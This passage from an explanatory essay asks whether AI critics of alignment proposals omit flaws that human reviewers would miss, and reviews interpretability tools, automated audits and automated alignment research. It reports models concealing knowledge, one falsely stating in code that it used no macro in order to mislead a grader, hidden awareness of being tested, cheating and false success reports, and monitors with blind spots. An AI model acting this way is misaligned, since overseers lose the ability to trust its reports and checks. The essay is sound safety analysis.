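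The researchers then tested the oracles on models with hidden knowledge. When models had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it, the oracle identified the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method. On models that followed hidden instructions without revealing them, the scores were 59 and 52 per cent. Other models had learned facts about fictional people. When the text contained only a person's name, oracles answered questions about these facts correctly about 14 per cent of the time for open models and 35 per cent for Claude Haiku 3.5.

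An oracle can reveal things that a model hasn't said, but on the secret words it was wrong roughly four times in five. Karvonen and colleagues did not train the oracles to express uncertainty, and the oracles usually answer even when they are guessing.

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) found a simple way to remove many wrong guesses. They took ten answers to each question and kept a result only if at least eight agreed. On the secret words, accuracy rose from 46.6 to 94.3 per cent, but only 19.4 per cent of the questions still got an answer. A reviewer could take an answer that passed this filter seriously, but couldn't conclude anything when no answer passed.

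A plain "no" is also weak evidence, because some of the oracles answer "no" to almost everything. On a test for flattery, one oracle's stated answers scored 50 per cent, which is chance, but the relative strength of its "yes" and "no" gave a ranking score of 0.83. Someone asking an oracle whether the critic doubts the labels should therefore compare the strength of "yes" for the flawed and sound versions of a proposal.

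The most serious problem for critics is text inversion, in which an oracle reconstructs the text from the activations and bases its answer on the reconstruction. Given the critic's activations, an oracle might reconstruct the honesty-probe proposal and find flaw B itself, even if the critic never found it. This problem didn't arise with the secret words because they weren't in the text, but the proposal contains everything needed to find flaw B.

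Bauer and colleagues tried to reduce text inversion through better training data. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning in two and write questions about the second part. These had to be hard to answer from the words of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. This produced the largest single gain on their benchmark, from 0.244 to 0.310 on a scale where chance is zero, and all their changes together raised the score to 0.435. The oracles still hallucinate frequently. A sensible control for a critic would be to give a similar model only the text of the proposal. If that model finds flaw B as often as the oracle does, the oracle's answer is weak evidence about the critic.

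### Turning activations into text and back

Another tool avoids both the question and the labels. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. The first turns an activation into a few short paragraphs, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from those paragraphs alone. Both copies learn to make the reconstruction closer to the original.

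This method is attractive for detecting human simulation because the reward doesn't depend on whether anyone finds the explanation convincing. But expectations can still influence the explanations through the initial training. Without this training, the first copy produced nonsense, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 imagined what a model reading the text would be thinking about. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. The finished autoencoders recovered 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations, and a doubt about the annotators could be in the variation they didn't recover.

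Several of the findings resemble a critic's omissions. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a calculator that the researchers had rigged to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. Explanations of its activations referred to something being incorrect, but only at the point where it gave the answer. In another, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro after being told not to, and added a line to its code stating that it had used none. The explanations described this line as a way to mislead a grader, but the model's written output never described it that way.

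The researchers also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. These signs appeared in more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never voiced the suspicion. On ordinary coding work the rate was 4 per cent. Nobody can check directly what the model believed, so the researchers changed the conditions. More realistic prompts tended to lower the rate, and artificially strengthening the model's representation of being tested raised it.

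Perhaps the closest parallel is a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit the known biases of reward models and to conceal this. AI auditors equipped with an autoencoder could trace its odd behaviour to this cause without seeing its training data. A critic that deliberately wrote for its graders might be detectable in a similar way. But this model had been trained on documents describing the biases, so it already had a concept for what it was doing, and a human simulator may have none. The result also depended on the layer, since the output of autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned particular biases but never reward models.

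### How far to trust an explanation

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the explanations make false claims about the text "at a substantial rate", and that further training did not reduce it. The false claims are usually related to the text's subject. For example, an explanation of a passage on Korean history might name a source that the passage doesn't mention. Claims about general themes are more reliable than claims about specific details, and claims that recur at several nearby tokens are more likely to be true. An explanation of the critic's activations might therefore correctly report that the critic doubts the labels but give the wrong reason.

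These error rates apply only to claims about the text, which anyone can check. Nobody knows how often the explanations are wrong about what a model is thinking, but they certainly miss things. In a test where the model could resort to blackmail, its responses openly mentioned a suspicion of being tested more often than the explanations did. This was partly because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each response, but even explanations of tokens right next to the open statement didn't mention the suspicion.

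Editing an explanation is a stronger check. The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words to fit "mouse" in an explanation of a half-written poem, then turned the original and edited versions back into activations. They added the difference to the model's own activations, and about half the time the poem's rhyme changed to match. With a critic, one could edit an explanation that expressed doubt about the annotators so that it described independent labels instead. If the critic's forecast for the honesty probe then became more favorable, the doubt was probably real and the critic was using it. If its critique stayed the same, the doubt wasn't affecting the critique.

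Activations also have an advantage over follow-up questions, which rely on an honest answer and can alert the critic to a flaw it had missed. A later question can't affect activations saved while the critic was writing.

### Use in audits and monitoring

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to fully explain neural networks towards safety work that could be useful within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that a model's written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If a critic leaves flaw B out of its critique, a reviewer may not find it in the critic's written reasoning either.

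Lindsey argues that less readable reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations. Anthropic used autoencoders in its audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before deployment, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider them to take too much compute to apply to every token of a large training run. An autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token proposal would produce about 5 million tokens of text. Reviewers would have to choose which tokens to explain, such as those at the ends of paragraphs about results.

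### When the flaw is a chain of reasoning

A secret word is a single concept that the model needs throughout the game. Recognising flaw B takes several steps, and the facts behind it may be far apart in the text. The critic might represent the reuse of annotators while reading an appendix and the 95 per cent accuracy while reading the results. A reviewer who saw both in the explanations could work out the objection from them and wrongly credit the critic with it.

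Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report a preliminary result in *Circuits Updates* that an improved "lens" for reading concepts from a model's middle layers more reliably picked out the intermediate values the model used in its reasoning. Such a lens might show "annotators" and "bias" at the right moments, but a list of concepts doesn't show that the critic connected them, and without that connection it had no objection to leave out.

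The critic's conclusion may be easier to find than the chain of reasoning behind it. A critic that has worked out flaw B will probably represent something like "this accuracy can't be trusted" for the rest of its reading, and autoencoders report recurring themes best. Current tools are therefore more likely to show that a critic has doubts, and roughly where, than to supply the argument. Reviewers could take the passage back to the critic and ask what is wrong with it. Checking a false lead would take them a few minutes when the flaw is as concrete as flaw B.

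These tools are less likely to reveal flaws that involve concepts people lack. A probe needs examples of the flaw, and an oracle needs someone to ask it about the flaw. An autoencoder needs neither, but it has to describe the flaw in ordinary words, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that some information in activations may be impossible to verbalise. None of these studies looked inside a critic of research proposals, so even for flaws like B, we can only extrapolate from results on secret words, arithmetic and safety tests.

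## How much does this failure threaten plans to automate alignment research?

Researchers can't yet be sure from a critic's behaviour or activations that it has reported every flaw it detected. How much this matters depends on what they use the critic for. The most ambitious plan, which Leike proposed in March 2022 on his blog *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, is to have an AI system do much of the alignment research. This can work only if people recognise good research when the system produces it.

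### Are most convincing proposals wrong?

Leike's essay, *A minimal viable product for alignment*, started a long online argument about whether people could do this. John Wentworth appears to have raised the main objection, since the commenter who raised it mentions his own recent post on "True Names", meaning robust formulations of a concept. Christiano appears to have replied to him, because another commenter associates the person replying with the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded.

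Wentworth asks readers to imagine every possible ten-page document. Some would look like good alignment proposals to a human evaluator, and fewer would also be good. Being good is an extra, complicated condition, and in such a large space each extra condition exponentially shrinks the number of documents that qualify. By this argument, nearly all the proposals that look good are bad.

Another commenter illustrated the argument with invented numbers. Of all possible strings of 10,000 bits, perhaps 2^200 are proposals that look promising and 2^100 are correct. A system that picked a promising proposal at random would be right about once in 10^30 tries. A further comment includes a guess that 2^250 proposals would still persuade Christiano after a day's thought, and 2^150 after five years. Even the five-year figure leaves about a quadrillion persuasive proposals for every correct one.

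Christiano replies that the same counting argument applies to people. It implies that someone who tried to write a convincing alignment proposal would almost certainly produce a persuasive but bad one, which he considers only partly true. He prefers to ask what would happen if we delegated the work to sociopathic humans. Fooling the evaluator is obviously easier than doing good work if the evaluation is short, but he thinks good work rapidly becomes easier if the evaluation is long and similarly informed critics point out holes.

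Wentworth answers that people who write a proposal can examine the reasoning behind it, and that faking a whole thought process is harder for a person than faking a result. An AI may think so differently from us that it could more easily fake reasoning people can follow than reason that way.

Christiano seems right about the counting argument, because the number of possible documents of each kind doesn't show which ones a trained system is likely to write. A weaker version of the objection still holds, because rewarding a system for approval pushes it towards whatever gets approval. One commenter notes that this problem comes from reinforcement learning on human evaluations, and that a system trained only to imitate existing research would largely avoid it. But a critic trained by imitation would point out expected flaws, which reviewers would have raised anyway.

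Christiano and Wentworth also disagree about how hard alignment research is to judge. Christiano places it between mathematics, where people can recognise a proof they couldn't have found, and fields that depend on complicated judgement. Wentworth thinks judging is easy only in fields with robust formulations, which alignment lacks. Another participant compares alignment to cryptography. Designing the encryption standard AES took perhaps a tenth of the effort that went into learning what attacks a cipher must withstand, and there is still no proof that AES is secure. Christiano replies that recognising a good cipher is still easier than inventing one. Both points can be true, but if most of the work is finding out what can go wrong, a plan to automate research depends heavily on its critics.

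*Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* summarises a related worry, held by Wentworth and Eliezer Yudkowsky, as "garbage-in, garbage-out". People want AI's help because they don't know how to do this research, so they may train the AI to repeat their own bad ideas. Grading research is easier than producing it, though perhaps only slightly.

### What AI assistance has to add

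Leike joined the argument in a comment that links to his essay on AI-assisted feedback. He agrees that people will eventually find it very hard to tell good AI-written proposals from ones that only look good. He doubts that unaided people could reject every bad proposal, though he doesn't rule it out for proposals from the first systems that do useful alignment research. He is fairly optimistic that AI assistance will expose flaws that are too hard for people to find alone.

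An invented example shows how much this hope depends on the critic. Suppose a system writes 1,000 promising proposals, of which 100 are sound. Another 600 have a fatal flaw that reviewers notice unaided 90% of the time, and the remaining 300 have a fatal flaw that reviewers never notice unaided but would recognize if someone explained it.

Without help, reviewers approve 460 proposals: the 100 sound ones, 60 with easier flaws that they missed, and all 300 with harder flaws. Only 22 per cent of the approved proposals are sound. With a critic that detects and reports nine in ten of the harder flaws, reviewers approve 190 proposals, of which 53 per cent are sound. If the critic detects the same flaws but reports only expected ones, reviewers approve the same 460 proposals as they would without it.

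A critic that reports only the flaws its reviewers would accept would do as well as the honest critic with these reviewers, because they accept every flaw once they hear it. But most reviewers would reject flaw B, that the honesty probe may track the annotators' beliefs. With them, only the honest critic would record the objection, and someone could then test it later.

Leike also says that avoiding bad proposals matters much more than accepting every good one, because developers can replace lost good proposals by spending more on compute. Omitting flaw B is therefore the worse of the human simulator's two mistakes, since reviewers may then approve a bad plan, and generating more proposals doesn't correct that. If objection C (the method will not scale) leads reviewers to reject a sound plan, the system can write another.

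Christiano's reply about long evaluations relies on critics in the same way. A commenter in the same discussion expects AI assistance to fail in some cases, for the reasons given in the report on eliciting latent knowledge, but thinks models may help enough with alignment before this becomes a serious problem. That seems plausible for flaws that people can understand once someone explains them.

### Misleading research without sabotage

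Bowkis and colleagues examine a version of Leike's plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to assess the next. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model is not scheming. Bowkis and colleagues are more worried that this assessment will be convincing but wrong, even though no agent tried to sabotage it, than that researchers will find no solution and know they have failed.

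Current models show signs of careless or dishonest work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 per cent of samples. People can catch many such errors fairly easily today, but training on human approval would leave mostly the errors people miss.

The invented proposals show how review can have this effect even before any training. A third of the flawed proposals had a flaw that reviewers would never notice unaided. Without an honest critic, these make up five-sixths of the flawed proposals that reviewers approve. If developers trained the research system on the approved proposals, its training data would contain many examples of the harder flaws and few of the obvious ones.

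AI systems may also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, an agent names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A critic that simulates human reviewers would be particularly bad at catching such errors, because reviewers have little experience with them.

Science usually recovers from mistakes like these. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues fear that alignment researchers won't always get the chance to recover, because an overly optimistic assessment could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous model before anybody finds the mistake.

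The argument rests on how training works and includes no measurement of how often AI research contains errors that reviewers miss. It is a good reason to test for such errors, but we can't use it to estimate how common they will be.

### What are ten clean reviews worth?

Errors also matter more when they occur together. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next model isn't scheming. The combined evidence would be strong if the papers were independent, but all ten might assume the same theory of how AI agents behave. If that theory is wrong, all ten papers could be wrong.

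The same applies to a panel of critics. Suppose a proposal has a 20 per cent chance of containing a fatal flaw. Each critic reports the flaw 60 per cent of the time when it is there and never invents one. If *m* is the chance that every critic on the panel leaves out a real flaw, then the chance that a proposal with only clean reviews is flawed is

0.2*m* ÷ (0.2*m* + 0.8)

For one critic, *m* is 0.4, so a clean review lowers the chance of a flaw from 20 to 9.1 per cent. For ten independent critics, *m* is 0.4 to the power of 10, or about 0.0001, and the chance falls to about 1 in 38,000.

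Now suppose the ten critics are copies of one model whose training has taught it to always leave out the same 30 per cent of fatal flaws. Each copy reports the other flaws about 86 per cent of the time, so it still reports 60 per cent overall. At least one copy will almost certainly report any given flaw outside the omitted group, but none will report a flaw inside it.

| Panel | Chance that every critic omits a real flaw | Chance of a flaw after only clean reviews |
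|---|---|---|
| One critic | 40% | 9.1% |
| Two copies that omit the same 30% of flaws | 31% | 7.3% |
| Ten copies that omit the same 30% of flaws | 30% | 7.0% |
| Ten independent critics | 0.01% | 0.003% |

The nine extra copies lower the chance of a flaw by only about two percentage points, and most of that drop comes from the first. A thousand copies would do no better than ten. Someone who mistook the copies for independent critics would underestimate the risk by a factor of more than 2,000.

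Adding a different kind of critic helps more than adding another copy of the same one. If an eleventh critic reported half of the flaws that the ten copies omit, the chance that a proposal with eleven clean reviews still had a flaw would be about 3.6 per cent. In Litvak's test on psychology papers, adding different systems also helped, while rerunning the same one did not.

Using models from several companies may not prevent human simulation. Bowkis and colleagues point out that human reviewers share biases, and that models trained against the same reward model inherit its biases. Two critics with different weights could still leave out the same flaws because both learned what reviewers like. If both simulated the same reviewers perfectly, the second would report no flaw that the first left out.

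Developers can estimate how much critics' blind spots overlap by planting flaws and counting how often the whole panel misses one. But the overlap can change suddenly, for instance if a new model learns to do something that all earlier research assumed was impossible.

### Research that people can check

One reason for optimism is that some alignment research is easier to judge than the rest. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of work by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, they check whether a measurement improved. In normal science, they check whether the data fit a hypothesis or whether the mathematics is correct. In conceptual research, experiments and formal methods settle little, so people have to rely on thinking about the question.

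The honesty probe raises questions of all three kinds. Checking whether a new version agrees with the annotators more than 95 per cent of the time is measurement. Finding out whether the probe has learned the annotators' beliefs is normal science, since the team can test it on statements the annotators got wrong. Working out what a good result would imply about a much more capable model is largely conceptual. Flaw B is of the second kind, so an experiment could reveal it even if every critic left it out, as long as somebody thought to run one.

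Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of judging normal science and a weaker one in areas such as philosophy. He suggests automating the empirical research first, then using it to improve oversight and to study how AI systems generalise, which would make conceptual research safer to automate. This is a sensible order, and it would also produce better tests for AI critics before anyone had to rely on those critics for the hardest questions.

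Carlsmith also distinguishes evaluating a piece of research from evaluating the process that produced it. He thinks that if AIs aren't scheming, studying their behaviour can be extremely informative, even with little ability to look inside them. This is encouraging, because a human simulator has no hidden plan and no reason to behave better during a test. But he wants to use AIs' behaviour on tasks that people can judge well to predict their behaviour on tasks that people can't. That is difficult here, because a human simulator and a direct translator give the same answers wherever people judge correctly.

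AI assistance also may not make every reviewer good enough. Carlsmith doubts that it would enable typical workers from an online piecework site to evaluate new research in string theory. He is somewhat reassured that companies will face similar problems in automating other sciences and will want to solve them, but he warns that the solutions may come too late for alignment.

### Leike's case in 2026

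Leike is more optimistic than he was in 2022. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he writes that simple changes to training have been very effective at making Anthropic's models behave better. His main evidence is automated audits, in which one AI tries to provoke a model into misbehaving and another judges the result. On this measure, Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) was much better aligned than Opus 4 (May 2025).

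He expects people to be able to understand the work of an automated researcher at roughly human level, because alignment research is their own area of expertise. People therefore need a system that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust to do it, and they don't need to align a superintelligence directly. This makes flaws that depend on alien concepts less of a concern in the short term. It helps less with flaw B, which any expert can understand but many might overlook.

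Leike says his team spent a good part of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress. He thinks this may not prevent automation, because systems could compensate for poor judgement by trying many ideas, filtering the findings and repeating the most interesting experiments. Repetition guards well against chance results, but it wouldn't reveal flaw B if each repetition used the same annotators.

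A comment under the essay argues that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes and criticise one another, and that a field run by one model, or several closely related ones, might not correct itself this way. It adds that researchers make small judgements throughout their work, even when writing code or choosing what to plot, so reviewers can't check each one.

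### When a benchmark decides

Two studies from Anthropic's fellowship programme show how much AI systems can achieve in research when nobody has to judge their arguments. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model on a weak model's labels. They could run experiments, exchange findings on a forum and submit ideas to a server, which scored them by the share of the performance gap recovered, the measure Burns and colleagues had used.

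Two human researchers spent seven days improving four existing methods and recovered 23 per cent of the gap. After five more days and 800 hours of combined work, the Claude copies recovered 97 per cent, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method also recovered 94 per cent on mathematics and 47 per cent on coding, which they had not worked on. It did not produce a statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, although this was a single early trial.

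*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) extended the approach to ten kinds of misbehaviour, including flattery, deception and reward hacking. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed training methods and tested them on a small model, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt. They stopped after 48 hours, or earlier if progress stalled. Each method was scored by how much it closed the gap between the original score and a perfect one on each of three to five benchmarks. These results were combined as a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall.

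The best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap to a perfect score, according to Anthropic. In all ten cases, they also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each, and the agents' best method outperformed these ideas on all seven problems they covered. The comparison somewhat favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

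In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 raised that version's alignment score to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. These impressive results make it more likely that AI systems can soon do a useful part of alignment research.

A critic that left out flaws would have done limited damage in these experiments. If it had not warned that a training method was unlikely to work, the agents would have tried the method and got a low score. Chen and colleagues emphasise that a benchmark determines whether a fix works, "not a fallible human". They contrast this with problems they consider hard to supervise, such as eliciting latent knowledge.

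| Alignment question | What can decide it at present |
|---|---|
| Does a model flatter, deceive, leak private information or hide its uncertainty? | Public benchmarks, including tests that another AI model grades |
| Can a strong model learn well from a weak supervisor? | The share of the performance gap recovered on tasks with known answers |
| Does a finished model misbehave under pressure? | Automated audits |
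| Do safeguards hold against a model that tries to get round them? | Automated attacks on the safeguards |
| Does a model know something relevant that its answer leaves out? | Tests on models with known secrets, and otherwise judgement |
| Do results from a weaker model apply to a much stronger one? | Mostly judgement |
| Does all the evidence together show that the next model is safe? | Mostly judgement |

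The boundary between these questions isn't settled. Leike counts scalable oversight as measurable, while Chen and colleagues give it as an example of a task that is hard to supervise. Both have a point, because researchers can measure how well an oversight method works on questions with known answers, but they then have to judge whether it will work on questions whose answers aren't known.

### Who criticises the benchmark?

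Somebody also has to decide whether a benchmark measures the right thing. Suppose a developer asked a team of AI agents to raise the honesty probe's agreement with its annotators above 95 per cent. The agents would probably succeed, but a probe that reached 100 per cent would reproduce every mistake the annotators made. If a critic had left out flaw B when the developer designed the test, all the later work would have pursued the wrong goal. Bowkis and colleagues expect this danger to grow when AI agents start designing the measurements themselves.

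The August study includes a milder example of a problem that a score can fail to show. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their test could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and every method still passed. The researchers report this and say that the check rules out a collapse but does not show that abilities were unchanged.

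Some of the benchmarks also rely on an AI's judgement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 both conducted and graded the audits of the small models. Opus 4.8 checked the agents' transcripts for cheating, but the agents were also running on Opus 4.8. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, mostly agents that re-ran the same method to get a higher score by chance. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning. But a monitor that shares its weights with the agents may miss some of the same things they miss.

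Anthropic also concluded from the April study that if AI systems can easily produce and test huge numbers of ideas, the main difficulty in alignment research may become checking that the experiments are sound. Developers would then need critics more than they do now, especially when deciding what to measure.

### What reviewers can use such a critic for

A critic with this failure can still catch ordinary mistakes. If it points out a bug, a missing comparison or a test set that is too small, someone can check the point and correct the work. This works whether the critic found the flaw by examining the proposal or by predicting what a reviewer would say. False objections waste time, but the team can discard them.

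Reviewers can also use such a critic to decide which proposals to test first, as long as the tests don't depend on its opinion. A bad choice would delay better work, but the test could still reveal the mistake.

Treating a lack of objections as evidence that a plan is safe is much riskier than using the objections a critic raises. Reviewers can check an objection by looking at the part of the proposal it refers to, but a clean review gives them nothing to check. If a critic leaves out every flaw of a certain kind, it is just as likely to give a clean review when such a flaw is present as when it is absent, so the review should not change how likely reviewers think that flaw is. The same problem arises when developers reward research agents for satisfying the critic, or count clean reviews as evidence in a safety assessment.

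A clean review can still be useful evidence if developers have measured how often the critic misses the relevant kind of flaw. Suppose they plant 40 flaws about who labelled the data, under realistic conditions, and the critic misses 12. A clean review then makes such a flaw less likely by a known amount, and reviewers can judge whether that is enough for the decision at hand. Running a cheap experiment requires much less certainty than deploying a powerful model. For kinds of flaw that nobody can yet plant, developers have no miss rate, so they need evidence that doesn't come from the critic.
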